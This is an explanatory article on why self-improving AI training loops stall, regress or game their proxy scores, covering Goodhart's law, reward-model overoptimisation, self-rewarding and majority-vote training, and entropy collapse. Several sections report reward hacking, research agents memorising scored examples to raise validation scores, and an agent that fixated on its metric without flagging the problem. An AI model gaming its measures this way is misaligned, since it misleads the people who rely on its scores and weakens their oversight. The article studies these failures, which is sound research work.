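# How self-improving AI systems stall, regress and game their measures: the evidence and its use in forecasting

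## How AI systems improve themselves, and three ways the process fails

Self-improving AI systems help make better versions of themselves or of other AI models. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in the 1960s that a sufficiently capable machine could design still better machines, and the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber later described a program that would rewrite itself whenever it could prove that the rewrite helped. Parts of this are now ordinary engineering. Language models revise their own answers, train on data they generated, edit the software around them and run experiments on how to train other models. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,250 papers on such methods, 74% of which appeared in 2026.

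Many of these systems improve, but others stop improving after a few rounds, get worse, or raise a score that no longer measures anything useful. How far AI could speed up its own development depends partly on how often each of these happens and under what conditions.

### The improvement loop

Nearly all the methods share one cycle, the improvement loop. The system proposes a change, and an evaluator (anything that assigns a score) scores it. A rule selects which changes to keep, and the next round's proposals build on those. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses almost the same terms to describe an "improver" that proposes, evaluates, selects and applies changes.

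A small real example is "autoresearch", which Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding employees, set running in early 2026. In it, an AI coding agent, a language model that can edit files and run commands, tried to improve how a small language model trains. *Rehearse* (Ji and Ding, 2026) describes one round. The agent edits the training file, for example by changing the learning rate, which sets how large a step training takes at each update. It runs one training job, then reads a score for how badly the small model predicts text it did not train on. The agent keeps the edit if the score went down and reverts it otherwise, and the next proposal starts from the resulting file.

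*The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 changes that helped. Karpathy then applied the 20 changes to a larger model, which trained 11% faster. The loop optimises a proxy score, P, which here was the small model's result. P is meant to stand for a target ability or outcome, T, which here was better training of models that somebody might want to use. The 11% speedup shows that at least some of the gain in P was a gain in T.

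Karpathy's agent did not improve, though. It wrote its last edit with the same abilities as its first. Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas*, give a formal version of the loop that makes the difference visible. In slightly simplified notation,

A(t+1) = R( A(t), F(G(A(t))) )

where A(t) is the system at round t, G generates a candidate from it, F attaches feedback to the candidate, and R decides what to retain. A(t) appears twice because it is both the source of the candidate and the fallback if the candidate fails. Recursive self-improvement in the strict sense needs retained changes to make G itself better. A loop can raise task scores for many rounds without that ever happening, as Liu and colleagues point out.

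### What a loop can change

In the simplest loop, a model drafts, criticises and revises a single answer, and nothing persists after the task ends. This loop is unreliable without outside feedback. Chen and colleagues report that models largely fail to correct their own reasoning in that case, and that naive attempts can make answers worse.

A loop can instead change the model's weights, the numbers inside a neural network that training adjusts. The model generates solutions, the evaluator scores them, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely, usually through reinforcement learning. The score, or reward, may come from an automatic check or from a reward model, a second network that predicts which outputs people would prefer. The model learns from its own current outputs, so each update changes what the evaluator judges next. Engineers save copies of the weights during training,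 called checkpoints, and can return to an earlier one if they notice that a later one is worse.

Two common measures of such training are pass@1, the chance that one attempt solves a problem, and pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts does. A model with a pass@1 of 10% on a problem has a pass@10 of about 65% if its attempts are independent. Training can therefore raise pass@1 a good deal on problems the model could already solve with enough attempts.

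The harness is the code, prompts, tools and memory that turn a model into an agent. Changes to it persist, and people can read and undo them much more easily than changes to weights. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that edits its own program, is a loop that changes the harness. Finally, a loop can change how another model is trained, as Karpathy's did. The benchmark PostTrainBench scores agents on this kind of training.

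### Stall, regression and proxy gaming

A loop stalls when further rounds bring no measurable gain in T. It regresses when T or another ability that mattered falls. Proxy gaming is a rise in P, by means that do not advance T, while T stays flat or drops. These labels can overlap, since a loop that raises P by damaging T is both gaming its proxy and regressing. Many papers call proxy gaming "reward hacking", sometimes in a narrower sense. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), for example, counts only cases where the true reward falls.

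The scores below are invented. Four loops each tune a coding agent. P is the percentage of a fixed set of practice tasks that the agent solves, and T is the percentage of real users' requests that it would handle correctly. Each loop keeps any change that does not lower P.

| Round | P (all four loops) | T: steady progress | T: stall | T: regression | T: proxy gaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 38 | 38 | 38 | 38 |
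| 2 | 50 | 47 | 47 | 47 | 38 |
| 3 | 58 | 54 | 54 | 54 | 38 |
| 4 | 58 | 59 | 54 | 48 | 38 |
| 5 | 58 | 63 | 54 | 41 | 38 |

Only one of the four loops stalled at a useful level, but someone who sees only P would probably guess that all four did, because P shows two good rounds and then a plateau. In the "steady progress" loop, the agent is still getting better, but P cannot rise because the remaining practice tasks are broken. In the "regression" loop, the later changes do not affect results on the practice tasks but break things that those tasks do not cover. In the "proxy gaming" loop, the agent learned the expected answers to particular practice tasks but never improved.

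These patterns occur in real loops. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026) describes a single agent that rewrote the code of a retrieval system and got stuck at 1.10 times the hand-tuned baseline, however many iterations it ran. Adding agents to review, fix and criticise the work raised the result to 1.82 times the baseline, so the single-agent loop, rather than the problem, had limited progress. More often, a loop slows before it stops. In public logs of a similar system, Ji and Ding found that the share of changes that helped fell from 70% in the first two iterations to 43% from the sixth onwards, while the average gain from a helpful change fell from 3.6% to 0.3%.

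*Better Call Reward* (2026) reports an unusually clear case of proxy gaming in a legal reasoning model trained on a reward for surface features of its answers. Over about 15,000 reward calculations, the proxy reward rose from -0.5 to +1.7, while the true reward, which tracked correctness, stayed near zero.

That comparison was possible because the researchers had a measure of T. The standard substitute is a held-out test, an evaluation that the loop can neither see nor optimise against. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026), researchers gave AI research agents access to the validation data and told them to maximise the validation score at all costs. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, that score was more than 10% better than the held-out one. Because the researchers deliberately provoked overfitting, this figure doesn't estimate how often agents overfit in normal use.

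Held-out tests also confirm successes. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026), agents worked unattended for an hour at a time, writing software to process recordings of Quran recitation. The best program beat the existing production system about tenfold on held-out data and later replaced it. But the gap in raw scores between agents, which had looked decisive, disappeared once the experimenters told them about a held-out split. Ranking the agents only by the score used in the loop would have favoured those more willing to game it.

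### Goodhart's law

Economists noticed this problem first. Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy in 1975, observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) traces the familiar version, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", to later writing by Keith Hoskin and Marilyn Strathern.

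*Embedded Agency* (2019), following David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, distinguishes at least four mechanisms behind the law. The mildest is regressional. Suppose P equals T plus an independent random error, and T and the error follow bell curves of the same width. A candidate that scores 10 points above average on P is then, on average, only 5 points above average on T, because selecting for a high score also selects for lucky errors. The loop still improves T, but by less than the gain in P.

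Extremal Goodhart is worse and harder to foresee, because optimisation pushes candidates outside the range where P and T rise together. *The Little Scientist* (2026) found this in AI-written programs for a genomics benchmark. Across 197 programs, each written in a single attempt, the proxy and the full benchmark rose together for most of the range but diverged above about 0.87, and the program with the best proxy score in one of the pools was pathological. This happened without any improvement loop. Picking the top scorer from a large enough pool was enough to cause the failure, so human review between rounds does not prevent it if the reviewers also pick by P.

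The causal kind arises when P rewards something that accompanies quality but doesn't cause it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the example of answer length. Informative answers tend to be long, so a reward model may learn to reward length, and training then produces longer answers that are no better. In the adversarial kind, the system being optimised manipulates the proxy. Gao, Schulman and Hilton thought the models of 2022 were too weak to do this and warned that their results might not hold for stronger models. Agents can now at least exploit a test directly. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, some agents memorised scored examples, and stopped when a paragraph of instructions disclosed the held-out split.

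*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) separates a weak law, under which over-optimising P leaves T flat, from a strong law, under which it makes T fall. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that the outcome depends on how common very large errors in P are. If they are rare, the candidates with the highest P still tend to be good ones, but if they are common enough, the top of the ranking fills up with candidates whose scores are mostly error.

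In practice nobody knows that distribution beforehand. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) concludes that developers cannot locate the breaking point in advance, and therefore argues for limiting the optimisation of general-purpose AI systems. The premise is sound, but the conclusion is stronger than necessary for most of the loops in the research literature, because a developer with a good held-out test can spot the breaking point soon after passing it and go back to an earlier checkpoint. The argument is strong where the damage cannot be undone, which is the case Maier and colleagues have in mind.

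### The ordering of evaluators

Much therefore depends on the evaluator. Chen and colleagues rank evaluators in four levels. Formal checkers, such as programs that verify mathematical proofs, are at the top because they never accept a false proof. Execution feedback, which comes from running the code, the tests or a benchmark, is second. It is reliable but incomplete, since a program can pass every test and still be wrong. Learned judges, which include reward models and language models that grade answers, are third. They are limited by their own competence, and a system trained against them can learn to produce answers that score well without being better. The model's own confidence, or its agreement with itself across several attempts, is at the bottom. It is the easiest signal to obtain and the easiest to game.

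Evaluators at the higher levels cover fewer tasks. A model can report its confidence about anything, but a proof checker works only on formal statements and cannot certify that a statement is the one somebody meant to prove. The top two levels have no evaluator for much of what people want from AI, including judgement about which research is worth doing.

Chen and colleagues observe that the strength of demonstrated self-improvement follows this order across the 1,250 papers. They call it "a qualitative pattern" and "not a measured law". This caution is right because nobody has put the loops on a common scale, and a single annotator classified the papers. The levels also differ in more than their evaluators. Mathematics and programming have strong checkers, but they also have plenty of training data and problems that divide neatly into small steps, and either could explain part of the pattern.

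Experiments that vary only the evaluator are better evidence. Chen and colleagues describe the Mirror Loop study, in which models from three providers criticised and rewrote their own work for ten rounds with no outside information. The amount of new content in each rewrite fell by 55%. A single verification step at the third round increased it again. However, the study measured how much the text changed, not whether it improved.

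*Mind the Gap* (2024) uses the generation-verification gap to explain why the lower levels of self-improvement work. The gap is how much better a model's outputs become, on average, when they are selected using a verifier's scores. Checking a completed sudoku is easier than solving one, so a model that verifies its own work can sometimes pick out its better attempts and learn from them. When checking is as hard as producing, the gap closes and the model has nothing to learn from.

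### Closed and supervised loops

Chen and colleagues also sort loops by who validates the changes. A person may review every change. More commonly, an automatic signal selects the changes while people audit the results and decide what to deploy. In a closed loop, no human reviews the changes between rounds. A closed loop can still use outside information. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) allows external verifiers in its definition of self-improvement, provided the process runs without continuous human supervision. Loops do not always fit neatly into one category. Karpathy's loop ran closed for two days, and then Karpathy tried the results on a larger model.

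Closed and supervised loops yield different evidence. A closed loop shows how the method performs without human intervention, but most published examples are small. Supervised loops include the large ones inside AI companies, where people repair faults as they appear, so fewer failures are recorded and it is hard to say how much of the gain the AI contributed. In *AutoResearch at Production Scale*, human checks between runs caught the agent's fixation on its metric early, and the researchers added competing criteria. The agent never flagged a problem with the metric, and the system would have done worse without supervision.

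People still supervise the loop at the leading companies, as far as outsiders can tell. *When AI builds itself*, an essay by Anthropic, the developer of Claude, lists "closing the loop" as a future stage with the date "20XX?". Anthropic has reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development work and is not fully autonomous in any part it measured. But *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), which cites those figures, warns that company-wide percentages can hide individual closed loops. It proposes that companies report the level of automation for each category of task and flag any line of research in which AI leads every step.

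## Training on rewards from the model itself or from a learned judge

Learned judges and the model itself rank lowest among evaluators, but much of the early work on self-improvement relied on them. The gains were real and often large, but in most studies with long enough training, the evaluator's score kept rising after the gains had stopped.

### Over-optimising a learned judge

Developers usually freeze a reward model before they train a language model against it. In 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured what happens when that training goes on too long. They needed a true score for every answer, and people could not supply these fast enough, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judgement. They then trained smaller reward models on its scores and used them as proxies for it.

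As optimisation continued, the proxy score kept rising while the true score rose, peaked and fell. The curves were regular enough to fit with two short formulas. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the trained model and the starting one, where KL divergence measures how far the distribution of outputs has moved. When the method is to sample n answers and keep the one with the highest proxy score, the gain in true score is

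R(d) = d(α − βd)

and under reinforcement learning it is

R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

α sets how fast the true score rises at first, and β sets how soon the proxy's errors offset that rise. If α is 1 and β is 0.25 in the first formula, the true score peaks at d = 2, which corresponds to taking the best of about 150 answers. The whole gain is lost by d = 4, which corresponds to the best of about 24 million. With larger proxies, the true score peaked higher. Penalising the model for moving away from its starting point, a common safeguard, did not raise the true score at a given distance, so it worked much like stopping training early.

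The formulas are of limited use for prediction because fitting α and β requires true scores, which a developer with only a proxy doesn't have. Later experiments with quite different rewards, described below, show the same rise and fall in true reward, though the pattern isn't universal. In *Better Call Reward*, the legal reasoning model's true reward never rose.

### A model that grades its own answers

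A frozen judge cannot improve as the model does, so Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, used one model both to write answers and to grade them. They started from Meta's Llama 2 70B and fine-tuned it on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of grading. In each round after that, the model wrote four answers to every new prompt and graded each answer out of five three times, and the three grades were averaged. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers were then paired for direct preference optimisation, a training method that makes the higher-scoring answer in each pair more likely and the lower-scoring one less likely. The resulting model wrote and graded the answers in the next round.

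With GPT-4 as the judge, the three successive models beat GPT-4 Turbo 9.94%, 15.38% and 20.44% of the time. The first model had not yet trained on its own grades, so the evidence covers only two rounds of self-grading. The model also became a better judge. It did not improve at mathematics or logical reasoning, so Yuan and colleagues concluded that the training mainly helped it use what it already knew. They expected the gains to level off.

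According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a judge that stops improving no longer gives useful feedback and causes reward hacking. A successor method, Meta-Rewarding, therefore has the model grade its own judgments and also trains it on those grades.

A model trained on its own verdicts can get worse if too many of them are wrong. In *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization*, Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested this using "self-reward fidelity", the share of a model's own answers on which its verdict matches that of a stronger outside judge, here GPT-5. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on safety questions for three rounds and set the starting fidelity by flipping some of the model's verdicts. With no flipping, fidelity was 84.8%, and answer quality rose from 89.9% to 92.2%. When fidelity started at 80.6%, quality rose by only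 0.3 points. At 72.1% it fell by 13.3 points, and at 17% it ended at 11.6%.

These thresholds vary with the model and the task, so 80% is not a general threshold. In this experiment, about 90% of the answers were good to begin with, so a judge that approved everything would have agreed with GPT-5 more often than any of these judges did.

Most of the damage at 72.1% came from feedback between the model and its judge. Zhu and colleagues compared two runs that shared the same first update. Quality then fell by a further 0.1 points when they froze the judge, and by 12.8 points when the judge kept changing with the model. Freezing the judge limits how much a loop can improve, as Yuan and colleagues feared, but also how much it can deteriorate.

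### Rewarding the most common answer

When questions have short, definite answers, a vote among the model's own answers can replace a written judgement. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced test-time reinforcement learning, which trains a model on the questions it has to answer, without access to the correct answers. The model produces 64 solutions to each question, and the most common final answer becomes the label. Solutions that end in that answer earn a reward of 1, and all others earn 0. An ordinary reinforcement learning update on 32 of the solutions makes the rewarded ones more likely, and the process repeats with the updated model.

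Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model from Alibaba, improved from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, a competition for strong high-school students. Its average over four benchmarks rose from 31.1% to 54.9%, but its score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell slightly.

Now suppose that on one question 45% of samples give the same wrong answer, 40% give the right one and 15% give something else. The vote labels the wrong answer as correct. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, derive what follows. If p is the share of the majority answer, and training runs to its optimum with that label fixed, the new share is

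p′ = p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

where β is now the strength of the penalty for moving away from the current model. The odds of the majority answer grow by the factor e^(1/β) in each round. Real updates go only part of the way. With a factor of 2, the shares develop like this:

| Round | Most common answer | Runner-up | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45% | 40% | 15% |
| 1 | 62% | 28% | 10% |
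| 2 | 77% | 17% | 6% |
| 5 | 96% | 3% | 1% |

The right answer starts in second place and falls from 40% to 3%. If the first two shares are swapped, so that the right answer starts at 45%, the table stays the same but the right answer rises to 96%. The average reward equals the majority answer's share, so it is identical in both cases, and nothing in the training signal differs between them. In the first case, the right answer could recover only by chance, though with 64 samples an answer with a 40% share would still win the first vote roughly 30% of the time.

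*Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (Tan, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) shows why a confident wrong majority does so much harm. If 45% of samples give the same wrong answer and 40% give the right one, majority voting misgrades 85% of samples, because it rewards the wrong answers and not the right ones. If the two shares are swapped, it misgrades none. In controlled tests on arithmetic, Tan and colleagues held total error constant and found that rewarding wrong answers did more harm than failing to reward right ones. A milder rule rewards each answer in proportion to its share of the vote. In the first case this cuts the average error from 0.85 to less than 0.5, but it still rewards the wrong answer more than the right one, and it adds error in the swapped case, where the vote was correct.

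A 45–40 split is close to the worst case. On the AIME questions, only 37% of the vote's labels were right at first, but 92% of the rewards were. The model's wrong answers were so scattered that few matched the wrong label, and the rest correctly earned nothing. Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit" and give it much of the credit for the method's success. It probably deserves less, because the model was wrong about 87% of the time. A rule that never rewarded any answer would have been nearly as accurate, and the model would have learned nothing from it.

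He and colleagues prove that repeating the update drives the share of the initial majority answer to 100%, assuming the majority never changes. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) contains a similar result. On this account, the method sharpens what the model already tends to say. He and colleagues also tested for sharpening directly by training a small Qwen model on 25 problems, one at a time, with a related reward for confident output. In 22 cases, training only strengthened the answer the model already favoured. In the other three, the answer changed between right and wrong.

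However, sharpening one question at a time cannot fully explain Zuo and colleagues' results. It could raise accuracy no higher than the starting model's majority vote, and their models went well past that. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) explains how. A training step adds up the updates from hundreds of questions and applies the sum to one set of weights. A question's own update accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. Updates from wrong labels mostly cancel when they point in unrelated directions, while updates from right labels share a direction and add up. Of 134 hard problems that the model did not train on, 66 started with a wrong majority answer. After 20 training steps, the majority answer was right on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as resampling alone would produce.

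Errors don't cancel when they have something in common. Wilson and colleagues found that flipping 20% of the true labels at random left the direction of the expected update unchanged, but flipping 20% by a rule about answer length reduced its cosine similarity to the original direction to 0.29, where 1 means identical. An off-the-shelf reward model scored 0.98, falling short of 1 because it favours the same kinds of answer on every question. Such a small bias, repeated over thousands of steps, is a plausible source of Gao, Schulman and Hilton's curves, though Wilson and colleagues compared single updates and did not train on that reward.

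True labels still did better. On the MATH-500 benchmark, 20 steps of training raised the accuracy of the model's majority vote from 74.7% to 77.2% with voted labels and to 84.5% with true ones. Gains in single-answer accuracy were much closer, at 23.7 points with voted labels and 26.2 with true ones. With voted labels, the model mostly learned to give its majority answer at the first attempt, so "sharpening" fairly describes most of the gain, at least in these short runs on one model.

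### From agreement to collapse

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) continued training for longer. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on majority-vote rewards, with 16 questions per step and 32 samples per question. The three training sets were 12,000 problems from the MATH collection, 919 from past AIME competitions, and 17,398 mostly harder ones from the DAPO collection. They tested on held-out competition problems.

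Accuracy peaked at about double that of the starting model on all three sets. With MATH and AIME, this matched the peak from training on true labels. With DAPO, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps, at about 75% of the level that training on true labels eventually reached, and then collapsed. During the collapse, the self-assigned reward and the KL divergence from the starting model both jumped. The outputs had turned into almost random text followed by the same final answer for every question. Training on MATH for more than two passes through the data also ended in collapse.

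This is a very pure case of proxy gaming, since a model that always gives the same answer always agrees with itself. Accuracy also ended lower than sharpening would predict. If the model had merely settled on its initial majority answer to each question, its accuracy would have matched the starting model's majority-vote accuracy, which is normally higher than its pass@1. The difference is probably due to the weights being shared across questions. This sharing let the wrong votes cancel in Wilson and colleagues' short runs, but it also lets a single habit, such as always giving the same answer, earn a reward on every question at once.

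He et al. tested whether better settings would prevent the collapse. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with five rewards, all based on the model's own votes or confidence, and tuned each one separately. Under nearly every setting, performance rose and then fell. The most stable combination they found collapsed at around 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data. The rewards failed in different ways. Rewarding the probability of the whole answer produced ever shorter answers, because each extra word lowers that probability, while rewarding low average uncertainty produced repetition. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports a similar sharp decline under majority voting in three other runs with Qwen models.

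Whether training collapsed depended more on the amount of data than on the settings. Over 600 steps, training on 32 or 128 problems did not collapse, but training on 512 or more did. When He et al. chose 32 problems on which the majority answer was almost always wrong, the model still improved on other tests. It can apparently memorise a few answers without changing much else. This largely explains why test-time training looked so stable, since Zuo et al. mostly applied it to small test sets. The larger runs collapsed, contrary to their hope of "unbounded lifelong learning on large-scale datasets".

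Collapse can be avoided, but the methods have drawbacks. Shafayat and colleagues could stop training near the peak by monitoring a small set of labelled problems, 1% of DAPO, but those labels are an external signal. Training on the easiest third of the questions kept the model improving for three passes. Taking all the labels from the frozen starting model also kept training stable, with comparable accuracy, much as Zhu and colleagues' frozen judge did. However, Wilson and colleagues found that labels from a frozen model delivered far less of the useful update than fresh votes, so the more stable method may also learn more slowly.

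Other remedies make the vote depend less on one model's tendencies. Tan and colleagues pooled the votes of several models and came within 3.6% of training on true labels. *Co-rewarding* compares answers across rephrased versions of a question. None of these remedies lets a developer know beforehand which votes to trust, and *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still identifies the lack of a formal framework for this as a gap.

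### What the theoretical guarantees assume

Against this record stands a proof that self-rewarding converges. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, study a loop in which the reward for an answer is the logarithm of the probability that the model itself gives it. They consider the chance, over questions, that after T rounds with n samples each the model gives its own favourite answer a probability of 1 − δ or less. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, that chance is at most

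(1 / (γδ√n)) · [ 1/√c + √κ₀ / (1 + √(nc))^((T−1)/2) ]

The term κ₀ measures the starting model's uncertainty. It is the average of 1/p, where p is the probability the model assigns to its most likely answer. Its influence shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds, so an uncertain starting model does little lasting harm.

The proof assumes that the class of models under study contains the one that best meets the training objective, and that a regularisation parameter is no larger than about 1/√n. It also assumes that, on every input and in every round, the most probable answer has a probability of at least c and a log-probability at least γ higher than that of the second most probable answer. This last condition covers future rounds, so it assumes part of the stability that the theorem is supposed to explain.

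It is also demanding for long answers. If the most likely word has a probability of 90% at each of 100 steps, the whole answer has a probability of about 0.00003. With the few thousand samples per round that Yuan and colleagues used, the bound on the probability then exceeds 1, and is therefore uninformative, unless γ is large.

The bigger limitation is that the theorem covers only the model's confidence in its own favourite answer, not whether that answer is correct. In the 45–40 example, the run that ends with 96% on the wrong answer fits the conclusion as well as the run that ends with 96% on the right one. Fu and colleagues describe the result as improving performance, but that follows only if the model's favourite answers were mostly right to begin with.

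### Self-critique and outside checks

Models run into a similar limit when they repeatedly revise a single answer without any training. *The Mirror Loop* (DeVilling, 2025) ran 144 sequences of ten rounds on arithmetic, code, explanation and reflection tasks with three small models, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The 55% fall in how much each rewrite changed, mentioned earlier, is an average across the models, which ranged from 37% for Gemini to 84% for Claude. Accuracy on arithmetic and code stayed level or fell slightly, so the smaller changes were not a sign that those answers had improved.

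In the third round, half of the sequences received an outside check, which could be as small as a single calculation. The amount of change then rebounded by 28%.

Stronger models may well do better than these inexpensive ones from 2024, but most researchers have stopped relying on that. Chen and colleagues found that almost every new system in their survey ties self-criticism to something external, such as running the code or retrieving a document. Unaided self-criticism still helps somewhat when a task has explicit constraints that the model can check one by one. In one study the survey describes, nine language models revised their own literary translations, improving fluency, style and terminology more than faithfulness to the original.

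Where checking is much easier than solving, as with sudoku, a model can usefully check its own answers. In one study, He and colleagues trained models on Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver must find an arithmetic expression equal to a target number. The score of an instruction-tuned model with 1.7 billion parameters, rewarded by its own verification, rose from just over 60% to more than 80%. The base version was more fragile and learned with only one of two verification prompts.

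*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds an outside tool to majority voting to verify answers, which can overturn a popular but wrong answer. The tool doesn't have to be very good to make a difference. In the 45–40 example, removing one in eight of the wrong votes and none of the right ones would be enough to reverse the direction of training.

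## Training on automatically checked answers: rapid gains followed by collapse

An automatic check, such as a test suite or a comparison with a known answer, avoids most of the problems of a learned judge. Its standard stays the same as the model changes, and it doesn't reward a wrong answer for being common. Training on such checks produced reasoning models, beginning with OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, that made large gains in mathematics and programming. Yet in many published runs, most of the gain comes in the first few hundred steps, and some abilities then decline. Faulty tests can cause this, but it also happens when every check is correct.

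### From a verdict to an update

A language model writes a solution one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The checker then returns a reward r, which is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. REINFORCE, an algorithm from 1992, changes the model's weights by

θ ← θ + η · Σₜ Aₜ ∇ log π(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁)

θ stands for the weights, η for the learning rate, x for the problem and yₜ for the token at position t. π is the probability the model assigned to that token given the problem and the earlier tokens, and ∇ log π is the direction of weight change that raises log π fastest. The advantage, Aₜ, scales the step in that direction, and Σₜ sums the steps over all the tokens. Plain REINFORCE uses the reward as the advantage, so it reinforces every token of a passing solution and makes no update for failed ones.

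GRPO, short for group relative policy optimisation, compares each solution with other attempts at the same problem. The model writes K solutions with rewards r₁ to r_K, and every token of solution i gets the advantage

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁…r_K)) / std(r₁…r_K)

where std is the standard deviation. If 4 of 16 solutions pass, each pass gets +1.73 and each failure −0.58. If 15 pass, each pass gets only +0.26 and the one failure gets −3.87. If all 16 pass or all 16 fail, no solution differs from the mean and the model learns nothing from that problem.

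GRPO also limits how far one batch of solutions can move the model. Let ρₜ be a token's probability under the updated weights divided by its probability when the model wrote the solution. Training maximises the average of

min( ρₜAₜ, clip(ρₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · Aₜ )

The clip function keeps ρₜ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With the common setting ε = 0.2, a batch stops increasing a rewarded token's probability once the token has become 20% more likely.

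### Why answers become less varied

Suppose a model solves a problem by method A 30% of the time and by method B 10% of the time, and fails the other 60%. The checker rewards both methods equally, but the model uses A three times as often, so A is reinforced three times as much. If we treat each method as a single choice and apply the average REINFORCE update repeatedly, then by the time failures are down to 3%, A's share has risen to 91% and B's has fallen to 6%, even though B was always correct. If only B solves a later problem, the trained model is less likely to solve it than the untrained model was.

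Policy entropy measures this loss of variety. It is the average of −log π over the model's choices, and in the example it falls from 0.90 to 0.37. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, derive an approximate formula for how one update changes it:

change in entropy ≈ −η · Cov( log π(a), π(a) · A(a) )

where a is a possible output and Cov is the covariance across the model's outputs. The covariance is positive, and entropy falls, when the outputs that the model already favours are also the ones that earn above-average rewards. That is the normal situation for a model that is usually right when it is confident. A rare output that succeeds has the opposite effect, but the model seldom samples one. When Cui and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, the covariance stayed positive throughout. The losses also compound, as *ENVS*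 (2026) points out, because each update samples from a model that the last update made narrower. Eventually the attempts at a problem are so alike that they nearly all pass or nearly all fail, and GRPO has little left to compare.

Cui and colleagues followed this process in 11 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, which they trained on mathematics and code. On average, the first 200 of 2,400 steps brought 76% of the total gain in performance and used up 73% of the entropy. By step 800 both figures were above 93%. Accuracy R and entropy H fitted the curve

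R = −a·e^H + b

where a and b depend on the model and the training data. At zero entropy, R reaches a ceiling of b − a. If a were 20 and b were 60, for example, reducing entropy from 0.5 to 0.1 would raise accuracy from 27% to 38%, and using up the rest would add only two more points. With curves fitted to the first 36 steps of training, Cui and colleagues predicted the final accuracy of Qwen2.5 models about 200 steps later to within about 0.5 points in mathematics and 1.9 in code.

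The fit alone doesn't show that low entropy causes the stall. Two quantities that both change quickly and then level off will fit a smooth curve even if neither affects the other. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) also reports runs in which entropy did not change as the covariance formula predicts, because clipping affected it too. Cui and colleagues note that entropy has followed different patterns in other models and in training on solutions from outside the current model.

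Better evidence comes from interventions. Cui and colleagues designed two that target tokens with high covariance. Clip-Cov leaves a random few of these tokens out of the update, and KL-Cov penalises changes to those with the highest covariance. verl's *Recipe* (2025), the documentation for their code, gives average scores on seven mathematics benchmarks. KL-Cov raised the 7-billion-parameter model's average from 38.6% under GRPO to 40.6%, and the 32-billion model's from 45.8% to 52.2%. When entropy under GRPO had levelled off, entropy under KL-Cov was more than ten times higher. So the narrowing probably limits performance, though removing much of it raised the smaller model's average by only two points.

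Keeping entropy up is also not enough to keep training stable. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons from training runs, describes a run with Clip-Cov that was ahead early but later collapsed into very short responses. In a run without Clip-Cov, entropy stayed high but accuracy repeatedly rose and fell.

Entropy is also not a reliable warning sign. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that a more severe collapse in entropy goes with worse calibration, meaning that the model's confidence is a poorer guide to whether it is right. But in a 15-round self-training run reported in *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), accuracy peaked at round 4 and then declined, while entropy fluctuated without indicating the decline. That run used majority-vote labels rather than automatically checked answers, so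 its decline may have had other causes.

### New abilities or likelier solutions

A model's score can rise even as its answers become less varied. For example, suppose a model solves each of two problems 5% of the time. Its pass@1 is 5%, and with 256 attempts at each problem it would almost certainly solve both. Training then raises its success rate on one problem to 60% and lowers it to zero on the other. Pass@1 is now 30%, but pass@256 has dropped from nearly 100% to 50%.

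*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models solved more problems when each model had one attempt per problem, but the untrained base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 attempts. During one training run, the success rate on the training problems with a single attempt (pass@1) rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) steadily fell.

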